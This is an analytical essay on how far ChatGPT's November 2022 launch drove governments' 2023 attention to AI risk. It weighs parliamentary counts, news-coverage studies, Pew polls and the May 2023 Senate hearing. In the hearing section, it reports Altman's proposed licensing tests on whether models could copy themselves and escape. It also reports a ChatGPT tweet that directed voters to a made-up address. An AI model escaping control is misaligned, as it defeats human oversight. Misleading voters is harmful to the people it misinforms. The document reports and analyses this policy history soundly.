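# ChatGPT's role in the 2023 surge of government attention to AI risk

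## What happened between November 2022 and November 2023, and what is in dispute

The artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Over the next twelve months, governments gave AI far more attention, some of it to dangers that officials had rarely discussed, including human extinction. Few people doubt that ChatGPT contributed to this, but how much is disputed, because several other things happened in the same months and some people had been working for years to bring AI risk to governments' notice.

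The main events, in order:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free "research preview".
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.
- 1 May 2023: news breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has left Google and wants to speak freely about the dangers of AI.
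- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before a Senate subcommittee.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, with hundreds of experts among the signatories.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

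Five of these eight events happened in the eleven weeks from 14 March to 30 May. Anyone who credits one of them with what governments did that autumn needs evidence beyond the dates to separate its effect from the effects of the other four.

### ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The model came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, well before the launch. Such a model continues any text it receives, but the continuation may not answer a question helpfully. To make the answers more helpful, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

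In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described how it trained ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to build a separate "reward model", which predicts how highly a person would rate a reply. Finally, OpenAI used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization to adjust the chatbot, over several rounds, towards replies that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI warned that the chatbot still produced plausible but wrong answers and would sometimes comply with harmful instructions.

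Little in this training method was new. OpenAI had used the same methods for an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. On launch day, VentureBeat described ChatGPT as one part of a GPT-3.5 series that included another RLHF model. DeepMind had also built a chatbot, Sparrow, but decided against releasing it, and Google was trying out its LaMDA in a test environment, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. The launch on 30 November mostly changed who could use the technology, since anyone could now type to such a model on a free web page.

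Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 accepted images as well as text. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom tenth. At first, OpenAI offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers, so most users kept using the older model.

Figures for ChatGPT's spread come from OpenAI and from outside estimates, and writers often fail to distinguish the two. OpenAI released very few. Altman wrote on 5 December 2022 that ChatGPT had passed one million users, and in November 2023 the company claimed 100 million weekly users. The best-known figure, 100 million monthly users by January 2023, is an estimate that analysts at the bank UBS made from web-traffic data. *The pitfalls of impression-based tech policy analysis*, an opinion piece in The Hill, is typical in stating the 100 million as fact; it adds that OpenAI's own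 staff had not expected growth on this scale. Even if the estimate is far off, ChatGPT spread unusually fast.

There is better evidence on who was talking about ChatGPT. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about it, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. That period ends six weeks before GPT-4's release, so neither GPT-4 nor the warnings that spring can explain the tweets. People with programming and mathematical skills tended to join early and to be favourable, while people in writing occupations tended to join later and be more sceptical. The tone became more negative mainly because such newcomers joined, as the early enthusiasts changed their views little. Rauchfleisch and colleagues also call the launch a carefully staged media event, which is hard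 to reconcile with a "research preview" whose success surprised the staff. The study covers Twitter users' interest in a product, which is quite different from governments' concern about its dangers.

### American AI policy before the launch

Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI on 30 November 2016, six years to the day before ChatGPT appeared. The Senate Commerce Committee promised a broad overview and pointed to a White House report from that October with 23 policy recommendations (*Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing*, 2016). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was one of five witnesses. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, spoke mostly about growth and the danger of ceding leadership to China and Russia, with a sentence or so each on jobs and privacy (full remarks in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*).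 The senators seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016).

Congress showed little interest in AI for years. House members formed an AI caucus in 2017 and senators formed one in 2019, but Jerry McNerney, who took over the House caucus in 2018, told a reporter that a typical session drew 18 or 20 of the chamber's 435 members. Gulf News published his recollection in June 2023, in an article about the "frenzy" that ChatGPT had since set off among lawmakers.

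The executive branch was busier. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, paragraph by paragraph. Ethics came up in 57 of them, so Washington had paid some attention to the risks of AI. But when officials named particular events as reasons to attend to AI, nearly 96 per cent of those events were what Schiff calls traditional: technical advances, adoption by industry, military rivalry and machines winning at games. The rest were scandals, disasters and protests.

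Schiff also found that Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's public warnings of catastrophe, made before 2020, were "hardly present" in the federal strategy documents. He counts expert concern as a traditional type of event, so the 96 per cent figure does not itself show this. One person did all the coding, and the sample leaves out hearings and lobbying. Still, the finding suggests that the warnings of 2023 drew more attention either because they were better or because the audience had changed.

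Two other federal efforts began before ChatGPT's launch. In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five non-binding principles on safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was already writing a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, as Congress had required in a January 2021 law. NIST had released two drafts by August 2022. It published the first full version on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so the framework could be mistaken for a response to ChatGPT.

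The federal government would have been active on AI in 2023 even without ChatGPT, and most of that activity would probably have dealt with discrimination, privacy, standards and competition with China.

### Four causes and three outcomes

Explanations of the surge draw on four causes. The first is *the launch* of ChatGPT, a free chatbot that put AI in front of millions of people, including legislators. The second is *the capability jump* from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which gave observers a reason to think that progress was faster than they had assumed. The third is *the warnings* about AI's dangers that well-known researchers and company heads made publicly in the spring of 2023. The fourth is *the advocacy*, meaning organised and funded work to put AI risk before governments, much of which began before 2022.

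The four causes interacted, so their shares of the effect don't add up to a hundred per cent. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its benchmark, and advocacy organisations published both the letter and the extinction statement. Journalists may have given Hinton a front page in May because their readers had been using ChatGPT since the winter. If the launch worked by making people listen to warnings, then removing either the launch or the warnings might have removed most of the effect, and the question of which one was the real cause has no good answer. A better question is what would have happened if one cause had been absent and the others had stayed in place.

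The government response has three aspects to explain, which are its timing (when governments responded), its scale (how much they did) and its content (which risks they addressed). A single cause may not explain all three equally well. ChatGPT might explain why hearings were held in the spring of 2023 rather than two years later without explaining why some of the talk turned to extinction, a subject that an error-prone chatbot does not obviously suggest.

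*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, summarises a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and Congress. The study found that legislators' attention to AI followed the public's only on economic issues. Their interest in AI ethics also grew, but it did not follow the public's. If that pattern held in 2023, public excitement about ChatGPT could have put AI on the agenda while others chose which risks to focus on.

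### Focusing events and policy windows

Most of the terms political scientists use for such cases go back to John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally the streams meet and action becomes possible for a short period, called a *policy window*. A *focusing event* is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves an issue up the agenda and may help to open the window.

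Sputnik shows how an event can give existing proposals their chance. When the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit in October 1957, Americans had been debating school reform for most of a decade, according to Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007), and the Senate had resisted federal aid to education for even longer. On the day of the launch, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, sent his chairman a memo, according to the Senate's own account, which is reproduced in STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says McClure proposed promoting an education bill as a defence measure, and the sponsors renamed it the National Defense Education Act. President Eisenhower signed it eleven months after the launch. Sputnik explains the act's timing very well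 but its content only in part, since reformers had wanted federal money for schools long before.

It is easy to call something a focusing event after the fact, and the reasoning is circular if the rise in attention is both the evidence for the label and the thing the label is meant to explain. Thomas Birkland tried to avoid this with a stricter definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because many of them, even disasters, change nothing. Whether an event leads to change depends in large part on whether organised groups are ready to use it.

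DeLeo and colleagues applied Birkland's test to COVID-19. The pandemic failed it because experts had expected something of the kind, it was not confined to one place, and it unfolded over months. Yet it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press. An event that fails the test can therefore still matter a great deal, through harms and statistics that accumulate.

ChatGPT's result on the same test is mixed. The release was sudden, and the public and policymakers learned of it at about the same time. But AI companies launch products constantly, the harm was mostly potential, and it is unclear which community it threatened, except perhaps writers and teachers. ChatGPT fits Kingdon's looser wording much better, because he allowed for "a powerful symbol that catches on" and for a policymaker's personal experience, and a senator could try ChatGPT firsthand. Birkland (2018) thinks Kingdon's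 original idea was too broad, and ChatGPT's easier fit may illustrate why.

*Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) is the best-known application of the framework to this episode. It treats the launch of ChatGPT and the rapid popularisation of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) as a focusing event that accelerated the concentration of power in large technology companies. It does not claim that ChatGPT caused governments to worry about AI risk, though readers sometimes take it as support for that view. A poster by Khanal and colleagues describes how these companies act in every stream: they fund research and shape the media in which people define problems, supply governments with ready technical solutions, and pay for lobbying. Signé reports that, as a result, companies can push some issues, such as the regulation of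 generative AI, ahead of others, such as AI ethics. In a feature published by his university, NUS, in August 2026, Taeihagh said that he and his co-authors had expected more clashes between these firms and governments, but that generative AI had instead moved the two towards "symbiosis".

The policy scholar Ulnicane comes closer to saying that ChatGPT drew government attention to AI risk. She places the initiatives of the G7, the OECD and the Bletchley summit in the context of a "new hype" around ChatGPT, but does not say how much it influenced them.

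The focusing-event reading's claim about corporate power would be weaker if the trend showed no break, since hiring from universities, lobbying and the movement of staff between companies and government were all growing already. Its claim about AI risk would be weaker if attention in parliaments and newspapers had stayed flat through the winter and risen only after GPT-4 or the pause letter. It would also be weaker if officials had planned their main decisions before 30 November 2022, as NIST had planned its framework, or if those who made the decisions knew about ChatGPT but were moved by something else, such as a private briefing.

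Counts of speeches and articles can settle the first of these. The others call for *process tracing*, in which a researcher reconstructs a decision step by step from documents and testimony to see what influenced it. A causal claim must first pass some minimum tests. If an official had committed to a policy before hearing of ChatGPT, for example, the launch did not prompt that commitment. Other evidence comes close to proving a claim, and McClure's memo, written on the day of the first orbit, is about as strong as such evidence gets. For 2023, much of the record consists of interviews with and recollections by people who already knew how famous ChatGPT had become, some of whom had a stake in the answer.

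## Parliamentary debates, news coverage and opinion polls before and after the launch

Legislators had been mentioning AI more often for years before ChatGPT's launch, so any estimate of the launch's effect on debates in 2023 has to account for that trend. The usual source for these counts is the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that mentions of AI and machine learning were still rising in the US Congress and the British Parliament in 2020, but falling in Canada's. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) shows that mentions across 81 countries grew nearly 6.5 times from 2016 to 2022. Only the last month of that period came after the launch.

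### Speeches, bills and laws

The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. HAI calls this nearly a doubling, though the increase is 74 per cent. Mentions had risen 6.5-fold from 2016 to 2022, an average of about 37 per cent a year. At that rate, legislators would have mentioned AI about 1,700 times in 2023. On this estimate, about half of the year's increase, some 470 mentions, was above the earlier trend. The estimate is rough because growth may have slowed or quickened by 2022 and the two editions may not cover the same countries.

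Members of the US Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, but the congressional calendar may explain part of the increase. Unpassed bills expire when a two-year Congress ends, and members reintroduce many of them in the next one. A new Congress began in January 2023, so a fairer comparison would be with 2021, the first year of the previous Congress.

The countries in Stanford HAI's sample, however, passed fewer AI-related bills in 2023 than in 2022, down from 39 to 28. American agencies issued 25 AI-related regulations in 2023, 56 per cent more than the year before, but they had probably begun some of these before the launch, since agencies often take more than a year to write a rule. Legislation is slow too, so the fall in laws does not show that ChatGPT had no effect. It does mean that the figures people usually quote for the surge measure talk and proposals, which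 take legislators little effort.

Some American state legislators also favoured regulating AI before ChatGPT's launch. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, count nearly 150 AI-related bills in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and found broad support for AI policy in both parties, including for types of regulation that one might expect to be controversial. Only 129 offices answered, about 2 per cent of those they wrote to, and legislators who cared about AI may have been more likely to reply.

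Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 1,557 mentions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21.3 per cent across 75 countries. The previous edition gave 2,175 for 2023, so combining figures from the two editions would show a fall in 2024 that neither reports. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the number of AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, but these two figures do not show when the increase occurred.

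*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, uses a better measure, AI's share of all substantive speech, which does not rise merely because a parliament sits for longer. Speeches that touched on AI made up 1.06 per cent of the total in 2023 and 1.70 per cent in 2026. The series starts after the launch, so it has no pre-launch baseline. Attention kept growing for three years, which is hard to attribute to a single product release, but AI remained a small subject even in 2026.

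*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It covers speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly, and combines language-processing software with close reading to identify how speakers framed AI. The study found that discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, driven mostly by concerns about ethics and regulation. American politicians emphasised defence, Singaporeans innovation and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament ethical governance. Swiss politicians said comparatively little about AI, and mostly discussed regulation.

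Because the surge occurred in four very different legislatures, a purely local explanation, such as an election or a domestic scandal, is unlikely. This suggests a common cause, but it may not have been ChatGPT alone, since GPT-4 and the pause letter were also news in all four places. The European Parliament also had its own reason to discuss AI, because it was working on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The four legislatures do not include that of Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit.

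Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found much less change in their study of the European Parliament alone. They analysed the narratives in its documents on AI from 2020 to 2024, and according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these stayed largely the same after the launch. (This CAIS is a German institute for internet research, unrelated to the Center for AI Safety.) Throughout, the documents presented AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern. Both findings can be true if the launch led members to talk about AI far more often but hardly changed what they said about it. This pattern may be peculiar to a parliament that was already considering a bill.

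### News coverage

Newspapers provide more data than parliaments, and with exact dates. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023, six months on either side of the launch. The articles come from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). The sample excludes paywalled papers such as the New York Times and the Washington Post, which members of Congress are rather likely to read.

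The sites published an average of 132 such articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it, a little over six times as many. The paper's abstract says tenfold, but six is the safer figure because the two monthly averages are consistent with the size of the whole sample. The increase began around the end of November 2022 and followed the same pattern as Google searches.

Some of the rise in coverage may be an artefact of the search method. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, and they mention signs that it favours recent pages. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles date from the first six months, which could reflect the search engine as much as Fox's editorial choices. But Forbes, which had the most AI coverage before the launch, published more than six times as much afterwards, so the search engine is unlikely to account for most of the rise.

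A general trend in the press doesn't explain it well either. Ryazanov and colleagues review earlier research that found AI coverage began to climb steeply around 2014 to 2016. One of those studies, by Nguyen and Hekman, found that coverage had declined since 2018, at least in English-language quality papers. If coverage on the free sites had also declined, the break from the earlier trend was clearer in the press than in the legislatures, where the count had been rising.

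To see whether the tone had changed, Ryazanov and colleagues used "semantic frames", which are types of situation, each with a set of roles. The Warning frame, for example, has a speaker and a topic, and words such as "warned" trigger it. A program labelled the frames in 49,120 sentences about AI, and the researchers picked out those related to danger or risk. The share of articles containing at least one of these frames rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent afterwards.

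Danger was therefore already a common theme, and the tone changed much less than the volume. The percentages work out to about 50 articles a month with danger language before the launch and about 377 after it. If the tone had not changed, the figure would still have risen to about 317, so most readers who saw a larger number of alarming articles about AI in early 2023 did so because coverage of AI had grown.

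The warning frame tripled its share of the danger language. Public warnings about AI could easily explain the increase, because the second half of the sample includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and Altman's testimony, and ends the day after the extinction statement. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the launch caused any of the changes in language.

### Extinction or AI in general

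This is weak evidence about coverage of existential risk, since an article about deepfakes and an article about human extinction both contain danger language. To find out what the dangers were, Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from before the launch and half from after. The share in which AI was the source of the danger roughly doubled, from 35 to 64 per cent by one reader's count and from 31 to 67.5 per cent by the other's. (In the rest, AI helped against a danger or the sentence was neutral.) Most of the increase came from sentences about particular uses, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams.

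The share for very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other. This category would most likely include talk of extinction, but also any vague reference to "AI risks", so the figures are best read as an upper limit on how far existential risk had entered this kind of coverage by the end of May 2023.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published from January 2000 to 25 October 2023. Of the 318 that used the term, they kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three researchers divided these up and judged whether risk was part of the core argument. They coded a risk as short-term if it was concrete and present, such as bias in facial recognition, and as long-term if it was hypothetical or existential.

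The number of pieces rose markedly from January 2023. Pieces about short-term risk increased most, while those about long-term risk increased modestly. Over the whole period, 32 pieces had no core argument about risk, 31 dealt with short-term risk and 11 with long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of those 11, and one mathematician wrote four. None of the computer scientists in the sample wrote a piece on long-term risk.

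Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces, and none of those was about long-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite outside party politics was leading the debate, with politicians relatively silent. (Their breakdown by type of risk covers only 12 of the politicians' pieces, nine without risk and three on short-term risk, but this hardly affects the conclusion.) However, opinion pieces are weak evidence that politicians were silent, because members of parliament can also make speeches, which the study did not count, while professors have few other ways to reach the public. The study is better evidence that a handful of academics raised existential risk in the Swedish press.

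Two of the pieces appeared in Göteborgs-Posten in February 2023. The first, on 18 February, accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. It argued that techniques such as ChatGPT were only a small step from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can) and so posed a major existential risk. The second, published six days later, had a title that translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, one of Bruinsma's co-authors, co-wrote it, so another member of the team coded it.

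The second article appeared almost three weeks before GPT-4 and almost four weeks before the pause letter. At least in Gothenburg, the first version of ChatGPT was enough to start a public argument about extinction. But academics started it after drawing their own conclusions from the chatbot, and one newspaper can't show how often this happened elsewhere.

Extinction is harder to find in parliamentary debates, where Suter and colleagues report that the leading themes are ethics, regulation, defence and the economy. Much of the later growth concerned jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* reports that the share of parliamentary AI debate connected to work rose from 18.0 per cent in 2023 to 33.8 per cent in 2026. Existential risk may have had its effect through a few officials and meetings, which counts of speeches would miss, but the broad rise in talk about AI was mostly about other things.

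### Public opinion and its pull on Congress

Among the Twitter users whose tweets Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed, about a fifth had joined the conversation within 12 days of the launch. Tweeting fell off in mid-December and picked up again in January, after news of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and of a paid version of ChatGPT. Over the two months, 51 per cent of tweets were neutral, 31 per cent were positive and fewer than one in five were negative. One of the strongest waves of criticism followed a tweet on 10 December by a user who had made a children's book with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers and artists objected that it devalued their work. The data contain no tweets from before the launch, so they cannot show how much interest in AI as a whole had grown.

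The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults both before and after ChatGPT's launch whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In November 2021, 37 per cent said they were more concerned. In mid-December 2022, about two weeks after the launch, the figure was 38 per cent, which is no real change. By early August 2023 it was 52 per cent.

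The December poll shows that concern did not jump immediately, but many people had probably not heard of ChatGPT by then. Pew found in March 2023 that 58 per cent of adults had heard of it and 14 per cent had tried it. By July, 18 per cent had used it. Since 52 per cent were mainly concerned about AI, at least a third of American adults were worried about it without having tried ChatGPT. Most of them must have got their impression from the news or from other people. Concern rose by 14 points at some point in the seven and a half months between the two polls, a period that also included the release of GPT-4 and all of the spring's warnings. People who were concerned about AI in daily life did not necessarily fear extinction.

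Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the study that Signé summarises, tested whether public discussion and news coverage of AI influenced policymakers, using data from 2017 to 2019. It compared weekly counts of 4.9 million public tweets carrying the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. When public tweeting in a given week was one standard deviation higher (a typical departure from the average), members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI, 22 per cent above their baseline. Extra coverage in the New York Times was associated with a 13 per cent rise. Congress had almost no influence on the public, only about 2 per cent, which makes it more plausible that the public was leading.

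Schiff then split the tweets by subject. The public's influence was clear on innovation and the economy, at about 20 per cent, and close to zero on competition with other countries. On ethics, which included safety, it was 13 per cent and not statistically significant. Over the same three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half.

The result for ethics is less certain than it sounds, because members of Congress posted only 413 tweets on the subject in three years, which makes it hard to distinguish a 13 per cent effect from none. Schiff acknowledges that the public may have some influence on this topic.

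The finding is also hard to apply to 2023. Schiff warns that an outside event could drive both series, so that the public would only seem to lead Congress. ChatGPT was such an event, since members of Congress could try the chatbot and read the same news as everybody else. The effect was also only an extra tweet or two a week, a much smaller response than a hearing or a bill.

### Telling the launch from GPT-4

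Comparing 2022 with 2023 does not isolate ChatGPT's effect well. ChatGPT's first month falls in the "before" year, and only a fifth of the "after" year came before GPT-4, which was released on the 73rd day of 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. The 74 per cent rise reported by Stanford HAI reflects everything that happened in 2023, including the warnings and the summit preparations.

The other series vary in how well they can date the rise:

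| Source | What it counts | How finely it is dated | Where the rise falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Mentions in legislatures | Calendar years | Between 2022 and 2023 |
| Suter and colleagues | Speeches in four legislatures | 2014–2024, with the launch as dividing line | After the launch |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | News articles | Dated articles, with monthly averages for each half | Around the end of November 2022 |
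| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish opinion pieces | Dated articles | From January 2023 |
| Pew | Concern among US adults | Three polls | Between December 2022 and August 2023 |

News articles provide the best evidence for the role of ChatGPT's launch. Coverage started to climb three and a half months before GPT-4 was released, so neither GPT-4 nor the warnings can have started the rise. The Swedish opinion pieces fit this timing. The evidence for legislatures is less clear. Suter and colleagues' study uses a period "after the launch" that runs to 2024, so it would fully include a surge that began only in April 2023.

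Even for the press, the date when coverage began to rise does not show how much of the rise the launch caused. According to a summary by Bruinsma's team, Xian and colleagues found that news about generative AI spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. This suggests that coverage rose in several steps, the first of which came with ChatGPT. A study that only compares coverage before and after 30 November 2022 attributes all of these steps to ChatGPT.

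Weekly counts of speeches would be a clear improvement, and researchers could compile them from the dated transcripts that parliaments publish. But GPT-4 and the pause letter came only eight days apart, so either could have caused a jump in late March. Legislatures are also slow to respond, because they take recesses and committees need weeks to arrange a hearing. A rise in May 2023 might be a late effect of the launch or a quick reaction to the letter, and we could not determine which from the date alone.

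Most of these studies search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so their counts could also rise without any new interest in the subject. After ChatGPT, politicians may well have said "AI" where they would once have said "algorithms" or "automation".

The launch reached every legislature and newspaper in these studies, so there is no comparison group. The nearest substitute is the trend before the launch. That trend would account for perhaps half of the 2023 increase in legislatures, but very little of the increase in press coverage, a sixfold rise within a year that began in the week of the launch.

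## What members of Congress said and did

Some members of Congress explained why they had become interested in AI, which counts of speeches and bills cannot show. A few had used ChatGPT in their work within weeks of its release. In late January 2023, Representative Jake Auchincloss read the House a short speech written by ChatGPT, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution, also written by ChatGPT, that urged Congress to pay attention to AI. Both were reacting to the first version of ChatGPT, since GPT-4 was not released until almost seven weeks later. Neither was a typical member, though, and both acted partly for publicity.

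By spring, interest in Congress was much wider. House Speaker Kevin McCarthy arranged a briefing in April with a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Gulf News. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led work on AI in the European Parliament, had contacted the House AI caucus in 2020 and found little political momentum. When he visited Washington in May 2023, he noticed "a different mood". His comparison is useful because he saw both periods himself, but ChatGPT may not explain the whole change, since GPT-4 and the pause letter had also come out by May.

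Many members knew very little about AI. Senator Jacky Rosen recalled that at a Senate briefing in June, some asked how AI learns and where it gets its data. These members had probably not compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 themselves, but experts who had may have influenced them.

### The hearing of 16 May

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the best-known hearing of the year. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), begins with a recording in what seemed to be Blumenthal's voice, which warned of disinformation, deepening inequality and the exploitation of personal data.

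Blumenthal then told the room that voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He had also asked ChatGPT why it picked those themes, and the reply cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights. He said it frightened him that ChatGPT might equally have produced an endorsement of Vladimir Putin or of Ukraine's surrender.

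At least three other senators had tried a chatbot themselves or through their staff. Marsha Blackburn asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate it and got four arguments for and four against. Amy Klobuchar's office asked it for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet it wrote directed voters to a made-up address. Mazie Hirono received a convincing speech on abortion in her style, though she wasn't sure which system had written it.

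This is the kind of personal experience that Kingdon thought could move policymakers. Senator Alex Padilla said that AI was not new, but that generative tools had felt "very tangible" to the public because of their interface and what they produced. Altman, a witness, said OpenAI released its systems while they were still weak partly to give institutions, including Congress, time to understand them. If so, the senators' experiments were close to an effect OpenAI intended the launch to have.

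The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of current AI methods. Marcus gave a different reason for his interest in policy, saying he had turned to it in mid-February after Microsoft failed to withdraw its chatbot Sydney despite its obvious problems.

### Social media as the mistake to avoid

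Blumenthal said Congress had faced the same choice over social media and had "failed to seize that moment". Senators Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Chris Coons and Cory Booker made much the same point. Several of them brought up Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Durbin said Congress had tried to give a young industry room to grow, and he was unhappy with the result. Altman objected that ChatGPT was not social media and needed a different response, but senators kept making the comparison.

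Senators' regret over social media helps to explain why a popular new product led so quickly to talk of regulation, when in 2016 the talk had been of removing barriers to innovation. It cannot explain the timing of the surge, since senators had felt it for years, and it is not one of the four causes usually offered.

Extinction hardly came up. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Marcus noted that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had still not said what was. Altman then said that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways.

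Senator John Kennedy was blunter, asking the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. But near the end Marcus noted that they had hardly discussed long-term risk, and Hawley's running list of dangers consisted of lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections.

At the hearing, Hawley asked each witness about the pause letter. Marcus, who had signed it, said he had done so "spiritually, not literally", to draw attention to the problem. Blumenthal worried that America's adversaries would not stop, and Booker said nobody was going to pause. The letter seems to have drawn attention to its concerns but almost no support for a pause.

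### Licences and a new agency

Altman proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Models would have to pass safety tests, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and outside experts would audit the results. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, but that he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents. He told Hirono that the licences were meant for future systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, and that existing models did not need them.

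Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted a monitoring agency with power to recall products, and an international body. Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI and doubted that a new agency was necessary, though she partly conceded the point when Booker pressed her.

The senators were divided as well. Graham was enthusiastic about licensing AI and compared it to licensing nuclear power plants. Blumenthal warned that an agency without money and scientific expertise would be helpless against the companies. Hawley expected the industry to capture such an agency and preferred to let injured people sue. *“Oversight of AI” and “Artificial Intelligence in Government” Hearings*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, found general agreement that AI should be regulated but none on how or how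 far.

Many of the senators' proposals predated their interest in chatbots. Peter Welch had introduced a House bill to create a digital commission the year before. Blackburn asked for a national privacy law, which Congress had never passed. Klobuchar promoted bills to make platforms pay for news and open their data to researchers, and Blumenthal recalled attacking Section 230 about fifteen years earlier. ChatGPT's release gave supporters of these proposals a new argument, as Sputnik had for supporters of the education bill. Licensing the most capable models was a newer idea, and Altman was its main advocate at the hearing. Durbin said he could not remember large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

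### The hearing of 25 July

The subcommittee met again ten weeks later. Five senators attended, compared with thirteen in May, but Blumenthal said many were travelling that day. By then the Judiciary Committee had held five hearings on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023).

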